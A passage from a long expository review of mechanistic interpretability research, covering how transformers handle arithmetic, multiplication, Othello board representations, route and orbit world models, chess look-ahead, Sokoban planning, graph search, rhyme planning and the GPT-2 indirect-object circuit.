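Comparisons between models have not established whether larger ones replace heuristics with a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Tracing found the same structure in Haiku and in a less capable 18-layer model, whose patterns were less distinct. Both results are evidence against a wholesale change over those ranges. But the models differ in training data, architecture and the way they split numbers into tokens, so any effect of size is mixed with other effects. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B has only slightly more parameters than GPT-J but adds far more accurately, and the helix account fits it less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of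 other sizes may learn different algorithms.

### Multiplication and the training signal

Training can fail to find a correct procedure for multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the product directly. A two-layer network got about 81% of the digits right but under 1% of the whole products. A 12-layer network did no better.

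Number the digits from the right, starting at 0. Digit k of the product depends on

ĉ_k = Σ aᵢbⱼ + r_(k−1), summed over i + j = k

where a and b are the digits of the two numbers and r is the carry from the previous position. The digit itself is the remainder when ĉ_k is divided by 10, and the next carry is the whole number of tens. For 12 × 34, ĉ₀ is 2 × 4 = 8. Then ĉ₁ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and carries 1, and ĉ₂ is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. The answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, digit 3 already depends on 10 of the 16 products of single digits.

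The networks quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, which the rough size of the inputs probably helps to determine. They learned digit 2 later but never learned digits 3 to 6, even though those digits were by then the only remaining source of loss. The training signal from them didn't lead the networks to the right combinations of inputs.

The same two-layer design can represent a solution. Bai and colleagues trained it with written intermediate steps and removed a few after each pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer were left. This network got every test product right. In its first layer, attention heads each pick out a pair of digits and store information about the pair at earlier positions in the text. The second layer retrieves the pairs needed for the current digit. Linear probes recovered ĉ_k much more accurately from this network than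 from the one with ordinary training. It also represented digits using waves, including one that separates odd from even and one with period 5, much like parts of the number helix.

They then repeated ordinary training with a second loss that rewarded the network for representing ĉ_k while computing the answer. The network reached 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. It therefore had enough capacity for the task, and ordinary training had failed because gradient descent did not find the solution, as with parity. Because the extra loss gives the network part of the answer's structure, it is more useful for diagnosing the failure than as a general remedy.

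The effect of scale is less clear. Going from 2 layers to 12 made no difference, but Bai and colleagues also cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95% accuracy, far above 1%. Their own networks trained on 80,800 problems, so the result doesn't show what much more data would do.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication requires distant connections only because the numbers are written as a single line of digits. If the products of digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and the paper reports that a model with 321 parameters is enough. That model's layout has the structure of long multiplication built in, whereas a language model has to learn it from a line of text.

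## Board positions, maps and hidden causes

With ordinary training, Bai and colleagues' networks did not learn to represent the running sums that multiplication needs. In some other tasks, networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence do learn to represent something that never appears in the sequence, such as the position on a game board. Researchers often call such a representation a world model. They disagree about how complete these models are, partly because their tests measure different things.

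### A board behind a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves is enough to work out the board position, but a disc may change colour many times during the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network, called Othello-GPT, received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols and had to predict the next one. The data didn't include the rules, the layout of the squares or the colours of the discs. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because a network trained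 without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Small neural networks used as probes got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained transformer and at least 25% wrong on an untrained one, so their accuracy depended partly on what the transformer had learned.

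To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, researchers edited its activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move and each missing legal move as an error. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is stronger evidence because the network could not have memorized moves for these positions.

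### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the black and white labels.

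To see why, let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of m and t can compute this product, which is XOR in another form. If the network stores m, the same activation means black on one turn and white on the next. A probe with a hidden layer can correct for this, but a linear one can't. Storing m also suits the task, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

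Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors and worked as well as the more complicated edits of Li and colleagues. A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the researcher may have looked for the wrong quantity.

Othello-GPT probably has other ways to predict legal moves besides using its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Few squares are empty by then and each is more likely to be legal, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions at this stage, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that several circuits contribute.

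### Many local rules

Updating the board after every move would take up to 60 steps in a row, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024) presents evidence that the model instead combines many rules that each cover a few squares. One rule applies when the opponent has just played A4 and the next two squares in that line, B4 and C4, are occupied. It pushes the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule ignores the colours of the discs, so it is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct its mistakes.

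The model also seems to use local patterns to predict legal moves. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 almost perfectly detected about three-quarters of the 1,036 disc arrangements that can make a move legal. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because a corner can't be a legal move at the start of the game. This resembles Nikankin and colleagues' account of arithmetic.

Singh, Wen and colleagues tested this idea more systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

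They also removed the neurons associated with one pattern that makes a given square legal. For squares outside the centre, this cut the square's probability by more than 90% in 34% of positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their pattern, but other mechanisms must also contribute, since the probability did not fall by that much in most positions with the pattern.

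Readers of the 2024 report replied that a collection of local rules may be an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of local checks, and if it made them all at once, the loop behind them would be hard to see. Whether the rules amount to an algorithm depends on whether a short description generates them all. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* uses such a family of rules, each specifying a direction and how many discs a move would flip before reaching one of the player's own. But even if the rules have a short description, the network's weights may not be as regular. Lin and colleagues think a bag of heuristics is the best explanation, though they can't rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside it.

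They also point out that Othello-GPT may be much larger than its task requires, which would leave room for many separate rules, and they suggest training networks of different sizes. Singh and colleagues report that Hazineh and colleagues could read the board linearly from a transformer with just one layer and one attention head, and that the representation grew stronger with depth. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board features in seven language models trained on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Neither result shows whether larger networks compute the board with fewer, more general rules.

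### Routes without a consistent map

Predicting legal moves is, on its own, weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because hardly any positions have a full column.

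They therefore proposed two tests that use longer continuations. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, so a model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, and the model should recognize continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, some of which used the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example contained a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They also tested how well the networks handled detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with random legal ones.

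| Training routes | Number of routes | Parameters | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 89 million | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest paths under varied traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 50% | 100% | 100% |

These networks almost always predicted legal turns, and linear probes could identify the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. It had apparently learned to produce good routes without learning enough about the streets to recover from a detour.

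Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over their neighbours. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't fully explain the network's mistakes.

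The compression test is strict, though. A state fails if the network accepts even one of 30 sampled continuations after one route but rejects it after the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each continuation has 50 turns and mismatches occur independently. An average of one mismatch per 2,000 turns would then make about half of the states fail. So the random-walk network's score of 50% doesn't mean that half of its map is wrong.

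Othello-GPT passed the same tests, scoring 98% on compression and 100% on distinction. A second version, which Li and colleagues trained on championship games, scored 0% and 27%. With random detours at 10% of moves, the first version still played 97% of games legally, while the second played only 5% legally.

The likely reason is that random games and random walks cover many more situations. Expert players and shortest paths avoid most of the available options, so a network can predict them well without learning where the other options lead. The amount of data also differed, since the random Othello games outnumbered the championship games by more than 100 to 1. But in the taxi experiment, the network trained on routes from varied traffic did no better at compression or detours than the shortest-path network, despite having about 11 times as many routes and 17 times as many parameters.

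### Orbits without a law of force

A network might predict a process well but be unable to use what it learned on a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by fine-tuning trained networks on small new datasets whose answers depend only on the hidden state. If a network builds on that state, then after a few examples its answers to new inputs should also depend only on the state.

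They first trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on 10,000 solar systems and used an automatic search to find a formula that fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. When they gave a model the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly, the same search found the correct law every time.

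Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned separate heuristics for different tasks and slices of the data. This is plausible, since predicting orbits accurately doesn't require a concept of force; Kepler described the orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them.

But the comparison may be partly unfair. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the positions may contain little information about that mass. This difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas didn't include distance. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a graph neural network recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. Its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the architecture, which suggests that the transformer lacked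 a suitable inductive bias.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to Othello. Surprisingly, after fine-tuning, a transformer already trained on Othello treated move lists that led to the same board no more consistently than one that started from random weights. The trained networks also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, the predicted board often had some squares wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves.

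This is compatible with the earlier findings on Othello-GPT, where probes and edits showed that the network's activations encode the board position and that changing the encoded position changes the predicted moves. Fine-tuning instead measures which features a network relies on when it learns something else from a few examples. This matters in practice because networks that did better on the fine-tuning test also learned more easily to answer new questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs.

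### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly, but many sequences give only clues about their hidden causes. The best predictor of such a sequence has to keep a probability for each possible cause. In a hidden Markov model, where an unseen state changes at random and produces visible symbols, these probabilities can be calculated exactly.

Take a process with three hidden states, each with its own symbol: A, B or C. At every step, the state has a 90% chance of staying the same and a 5% chance of changing to each of the others. The process then produces the current state's symbol with probability 85% and each of the other two with probability 7.5%. A Bayesian observer who knows these numbers updates their beliefs by

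new belief in j ∝ P(symbol | j) × Σ P(i → j) × old belief in i

where the sum runs over the three states i. If the observer starts with equal beliefs and the first symbol is A, the beliefs become 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. A second A makes them about 97%, 1% and 1%, whereas a B would make them 36%, 59% and 5%.

The three beliefs add up to 1, so we can draw them as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol moves the point according to a fixed rule. Over all possible sequences, the points form a fractal, a pattern with detail at ever smaller scales.

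Shai and colleagues trained transformers on this process in 2024 and found that a linear probe could recover approximately this figure from the final layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2026) describes and extends that result in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*. The test is unusually precise because theory gives the correct position of every point. In this process, the beliefs can be calculated from the next-symbol probabilities, so any network that predicts well must contain equivalent information in its final layer. The finding that a linear probe can read the beliefs is more informative. The network's output scores are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a constant, so good prediction alone wouldn't guarantee this.

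### Longer training and a reversal

Farrugia-Roberts tracked the belief encoding through 16 training runs of 10 million steps each, ten times as long as those of Shai and colleagues, using transformers with about 142,000 parameters. Prediction loss, measured relative to the Bayesian observer's, fell smoothly and followed roughly a power law, with each tenfold increase in steps reducing it by a similar factor. The probe's error soon followed a similar pattern, and the fractal became sharper.

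One further run lasted 100 million steps. Somewhere after 10 million, its probe error stopped falling, rose again and then appeared to level off.

Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a representation close to the exact beliefs but not identical to them, since a finite transformer can't express them exactly. Suppose a network moves along a line towards its final representation and passes the ideal representation one unit before the end. When the network is 10, 3, 1 and 0.3 units from the end, its squared distance from the ideal is 81, 4, 0 and 0.49, and at the end it is 1. The error therefore falls, rises and levels off even though the network only moves in one direction. Farrugia-Roberts proposed this model after seeing the reversal but before the plateau appeared, which counts in its favour. But a simple fitted version didn't match the measured curve, and only one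 run was this long.

The study varies training steps, not model size. More steps also mean more examples and more compute, but most of the later examples repeat earlier ones because only 59,049 different sequences of ten symbols are possible. The results show only a correlation between the belief encoding and the loss. Farrugia-Roberts didn't alter the encoding to see whether the loss changed, and we would expect some correlation anyway because the next-symbol probabilities determine the beliefs. More parameters might bring the final representation closer to the exact beliefs, but Farrugia-Roberts leaves testing this to future work.

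## Searching and planning ahead

Othello-GPT's activations encode the present board, but choosing a good move may also depend on boards that could come later. Search means considering possible future steps before choosing the next one. A chess program that searches tries a move, works out the likely reply and its own next move, judges the result, and then does the same for other moves. A network could choose the same move from the present position alone. For example, it could learn that a knight attacking two valuable pieces at once is usually good, and play such moves without representing what happens next.

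Strong play alone doesn't show which of these two methods a network uses. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that a network plans. The network must form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose its next action partly on that basis. Decoding a future move with a probe is evidence only for the first condition. If changing the network's representation of future actions also changes its next action in the expected way, the third condition is probably met as well. The second is the hardest to show, because it usually requires evidence that the network compares possible futures.

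### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network suggests moves to a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without that program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it learned from the results of searches by an earlier version. On its own, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can examine the activations for one square at a time.

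Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that the test would target more than simple heuristics. They then patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move lands, at layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any other square, excluding the changed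 square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads attend along the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where that move lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This intervention is the most convincing one because it removes the effects of a piece being on a square it hasn't reached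 yet. A probe could also identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

The puzzles are not typical of chess, though. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares it with other lines, so they claim look-ahead but not search.

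*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and the seventh seemed to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. The mechanism also varied with the type of position. The attention head that carries information back from the third move mattered most in puzzles where the first two moves landed on the same square.

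Cruz also used 609 puzzles to test whether the network represents alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which is some evidence that it represents both. But a network with a separate heuristic for each first move could behave the same way, so this result supports search less strongly than the earlier interventions support look-ahead.

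### Solutions that disappear before the output

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer of the same network into a choice of move. The moves improved with depth, from a rating of about 1,100 after layer 11 to nearly 2,300 at the output. But in many puzzles the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output. They collected 8,648 such puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues.

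The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on the puzzles the network failed, with somewhat smaller effects. The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move. Its separate estimate of winning chances favoured the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases, so it apparently wasn't misjudging the outcome. In most of the puzzles, the correct move survived until the last MLP layer.

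Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers increasingly favoured safe positions over aggressive ones. When they pushed the activations towards aggression, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This supports their view that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution. However, this push would favour sacrifices even if the network had not looked ahead, so the evidence for look-ahead in these positions comes from the patching and probing. The result suggests that training can produce a network that combines look-ahead with simpler heuristics that sometimes outweigh it.

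### A Sokoban agent that revises its plans

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that plays the game well. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, so training rewards successful play, but the network has no built-in component for predicting future positions. DRC is recurrent and runs its three layers three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of values for every square.

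Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's memory than with the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In selected examples, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and some changed course after running into an obstacle.

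The researchers then made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the routes became better predictions of what the agent later did. We wouldn't expect a fixed reaction to an unchanged board to keep improving.

To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally took. They edited its memory so that squares on the short route read as "never", and added the direction of the first step on the long route. With edits in the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. The levels were simple and built for this test, but the edits changed the agent's whole route, not just its next move.

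They also followed the first 50 million of the 250 million moves of training. At checkpoints where the probes predicted future moves more accurately, the agent also gained more from standing still at the start of a level. So the ability to use extra computing steps developed together with the plans, fairly early in training.

### How the routes grow

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of another DRC agent and found that the probes were unnecessary. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one value per square, and many of them stand for a direction. A high value in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold parts of a plan. Erasing what these had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing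 the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't mainly due to the number of channels erased.

The network extends routes through small grids of weights that apply equally to every square. One set extends a route forward from a box, and another extends it backward from a target. If a box and a target are eight squares apart in a clear corridor, and each tick adds one square to each half of the route, the halves meet after four ticks. At a wall, the network puts a negative value into the channel. The same weights carry this value back along the route, erasing the route so that another can form.

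If two routes leave a box in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active. This is the clearest evidence that any of these networks compares alternatives. The comparison is crude, because the network has no separate measure of a route's length. It favours short routes mainly because they connect the box to the target first.

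By strengthening the route-growing weights by a factor of 1.4, the researchers enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other trained networks. Still, 21 of the 96 channels had no clear meaning. The design also helps a great deal, because it applies the same local operation to every square at every tick. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

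### Reach that doubles at each layer

The transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) solved a more abstract problem. Each input listed a graph's one-way connections in random order, along with a start and a goal, and the network had to name the next point on a path to the goal. Simple logical proofs have the same form, with statements as points and "if this, then that" rules as connections.

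Suppose two paths leave A:

A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I

A → P → Q → R → S → T → U → V → W

The goal is I, so the answer is B. Looking one step ahead gives no reason to prefer B to P. A program could follow one path for eight steps, but a transformer can do better by working on every point at once. Each point stores the set of points it can reach, and each layer merges sets that overlap:

| Layer | Maximum reach | Farthest point in B's set | Farthest point in P's set |
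|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | C | Q |
| 2 | 2 steps | D | R |
| 3 | 4 steps | F | T |
| 4 | 8 steps | I | W |

After layer 2, B's set extends to D, and D's set extends to F. In layer 3, attention copies D's set to B, so B's set now reaches F. After layer 4, B's set contains the goal, but P's doesn't. Two more layers would extend the maximum reach to 32 steps.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same idea in a proof. If every point stores all paths of up to r steps, a path of up to 2r steps can be split into two stored paths, which one more layer can join. According to *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), theoretical work suggests that the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. The associative scan for tracking cups saves layers in the same way.

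To see whether trained networks do this, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and traced which parts of the input the important ones depended on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken chain of merges along the path led from the input to the answer. They found such chains in almost all examples for networks that had learned the task, but not for an untrained one. Many merges did not combine the largest available sets, though, so the reach didn't always double. The networks had more layers than their graphs required, so training put little pressure on them to use every layer fully. Other heuristics may also run alongside the merging.

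### Training examples and larger graphs

Whether a network learned to search depended on the graphs it was trained on. Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer networks on 883 million examples, with up to 41 points per graph. When they connected the points at random, the goal was usually one or two steps away, and the network did badly on graphs that required looking five steps ahead, even though its training data included some. They then built a balanced set in which every search depth appeared equally often and shortcuts didn't work. A network trained on this set was almost perfect on all the types of graph they tested.

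The method a network learned from searches of up to 12 steps also worked for 13 and 14 steps, but not for more. This is probably because its merges were incomplete, since full doubling would have reached further.

Networks with eight layers and a fixed width became less likely to learn the task at all as the maximum graph size grew, until almost none of the 14 training runs at a given size succeeded. Adding parameters by widening the networks didn't remove the difficulty. When the researchers tried this with graphs kept at 31 points, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but on average they needed no less training to get from there to the solution.

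Networks that wrote out their search steps needed only three or four layers, but they still struggled as the graphs grew. When the steps followed one path and backtracked at dead ends, larger networks learned from fewer examples, but each example took more compute, which cancelled the advantage.

Saparov and colleagues found that a network can fail to learn the search method even when it has enough layers to represent it, as also happens with parity and four-digit multiplication. This finding is better supported than their broader conclusion that standard training won't give future transformers a robust ability to search. That conclusion seems too strong for experiments on very small networks, and they allow that much larger models might behave differently.

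### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models are much larger, but most of the evidence that they plan is about choosing a word early. Lindsey and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that changing a feature for "rabbit" changed both this ending and the words before it.

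This is causal evidence for a plan, but choosing a target in advance is weaker than search because it doesn't require the model to compare what would follow from several endings.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first tested an easier case, the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model must already represent the upcoming word "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying them corrected many errors in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These mid-sized models therefore had part of the mechanism but didn't use it reliably.

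The results for couplets were less positive. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the two largest models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But the altered wording earlier in the second line didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When they removed the last word and had the model finish the line again with the rhyme features still replaced, it produced the new rhyme about as often after the original wording as after the altered wording. So the models often carried a rhyme sound forward but seldom built a line towards a particular word.

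Two other studies also found more planning in larger models, though their results differ for small ones. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested how much better probes could predict the rhyme from the line break than from the first word after it. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the difference was clear only in the largest model of each family. In Gemma 3, it was already present at 1 billion parameters (0.11) and rose to 0.38 at 27 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some planning even in the smallest models it tested, and more after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The studies measured planning differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

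Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce the loss. Ordinary training may also give them little reason to plan. The model predicts each word from the real preceding words, so even if it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it sees "an" when it predicts the next word. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so it might learn to plan sooner.

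## Comparing circuits across model sizes

The studies of rhyme and "a" or "an" found abilities that grow with model size. When small and large models can all do a task, they may or may not do it in the same way. The best-studied task of this kind is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call it indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object.

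### How GPT-2 picks the name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They found a circuit of 26 heads that detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one.

The model detects the repeated name at the second "John". Some heads there attend to the first "John" and record its position. Others, called induction heads, attend to the word after the first "John" and provide the same information.

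At the last word, "to", a second group of heads reads this record from the second "John". These heads change the queries of later heads, called name movers, so that the name movers pay less attention to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to particular later components without changing the head's other effects. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name repeats and so none is the obvious answer.

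The suppression step could work in two ways. The message to the name movers could be "avoid John" or "avoid the second name in the sentence", and both lead to "Mary". To separate them, suppose we insert the message from this sentence:

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

A signal about the name still rules out John, but a signal about the position now rules out the first name, which is Mary in the original sentence, so the model should answer "John". Using experiments like this, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses both signals and that position has the larger effect.

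### Backup heads and missing parts

GPT-2 gave the right name a higher output score than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. The average gap between the two scores, called the logit difference, was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation, 87% of this gap remained.

A circuit can match the full model's performance and still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to their circuit. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had matched the full model's performance about as well, so performance alone could not have revealed that those heads were missing.

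A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checks whether both get worse by the same amount. The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, some left a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit also doesn't explain the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task without those after the first layer.

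The account predicted that if the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. GPT-2 wrongly preferred "John" in 23% of cases when Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead.

### What counts as the same algorithm

Researchers can check whether two models share a method for this task by looking for heads with the same functions. In GPT-2, the name movers copied a name in over 95% of tests, compared with under 20% for an average head. Finding similar heads in another model is evidence that it shares the method, but a model can contain name movers and still do this task another way.

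Path patching tests whether the heads also connect in the same way. Swaps like the one between the two sentences above also test what information passes along a connection. The strongest evidence that two models use the same algorithm would be that they respond in the same way to many such swaps, including ones where a plausible rival algorithm would give a different answer.

Even then, whether two models use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is, as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition. Two models can both fit "detect, suppress, copy" even if, in the second step, one sends only the repeated name and the other sends only its position.

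### The same steps through 300 billion tokens

Tigges and colleagues followed the name circuit in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved over 300 billion tokens of training. They also followed circuits for matching verbs to subjects, choosing "he" or "she", and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each task and checkpoint, an automatic search found the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

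Individual attention heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which finds the next item in a sequence such as 11, 12, 13, lost this function near the end of training as a different head gained it. Performance hardly changed, so other heads must have compensated.

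To see whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues scored each step of the name circuit by

score = effect of ablating the proposed heads / effect of ablating all components that could feed that step

For example, if ablating everything upstream of the name movers lowered the logit difference by 2, and ablating the suppression heads alone lowered it by 1.4, the suppression heads would score 70%. The measured scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. These scores stayed stable after the circuit formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

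This is good evidence that the same main steps persisted while heads changed roles. But with a score of 70%, other mechanisms may also contribute, and the test measures only the steps the researchers already expected. They tested only the name circuit this closely.

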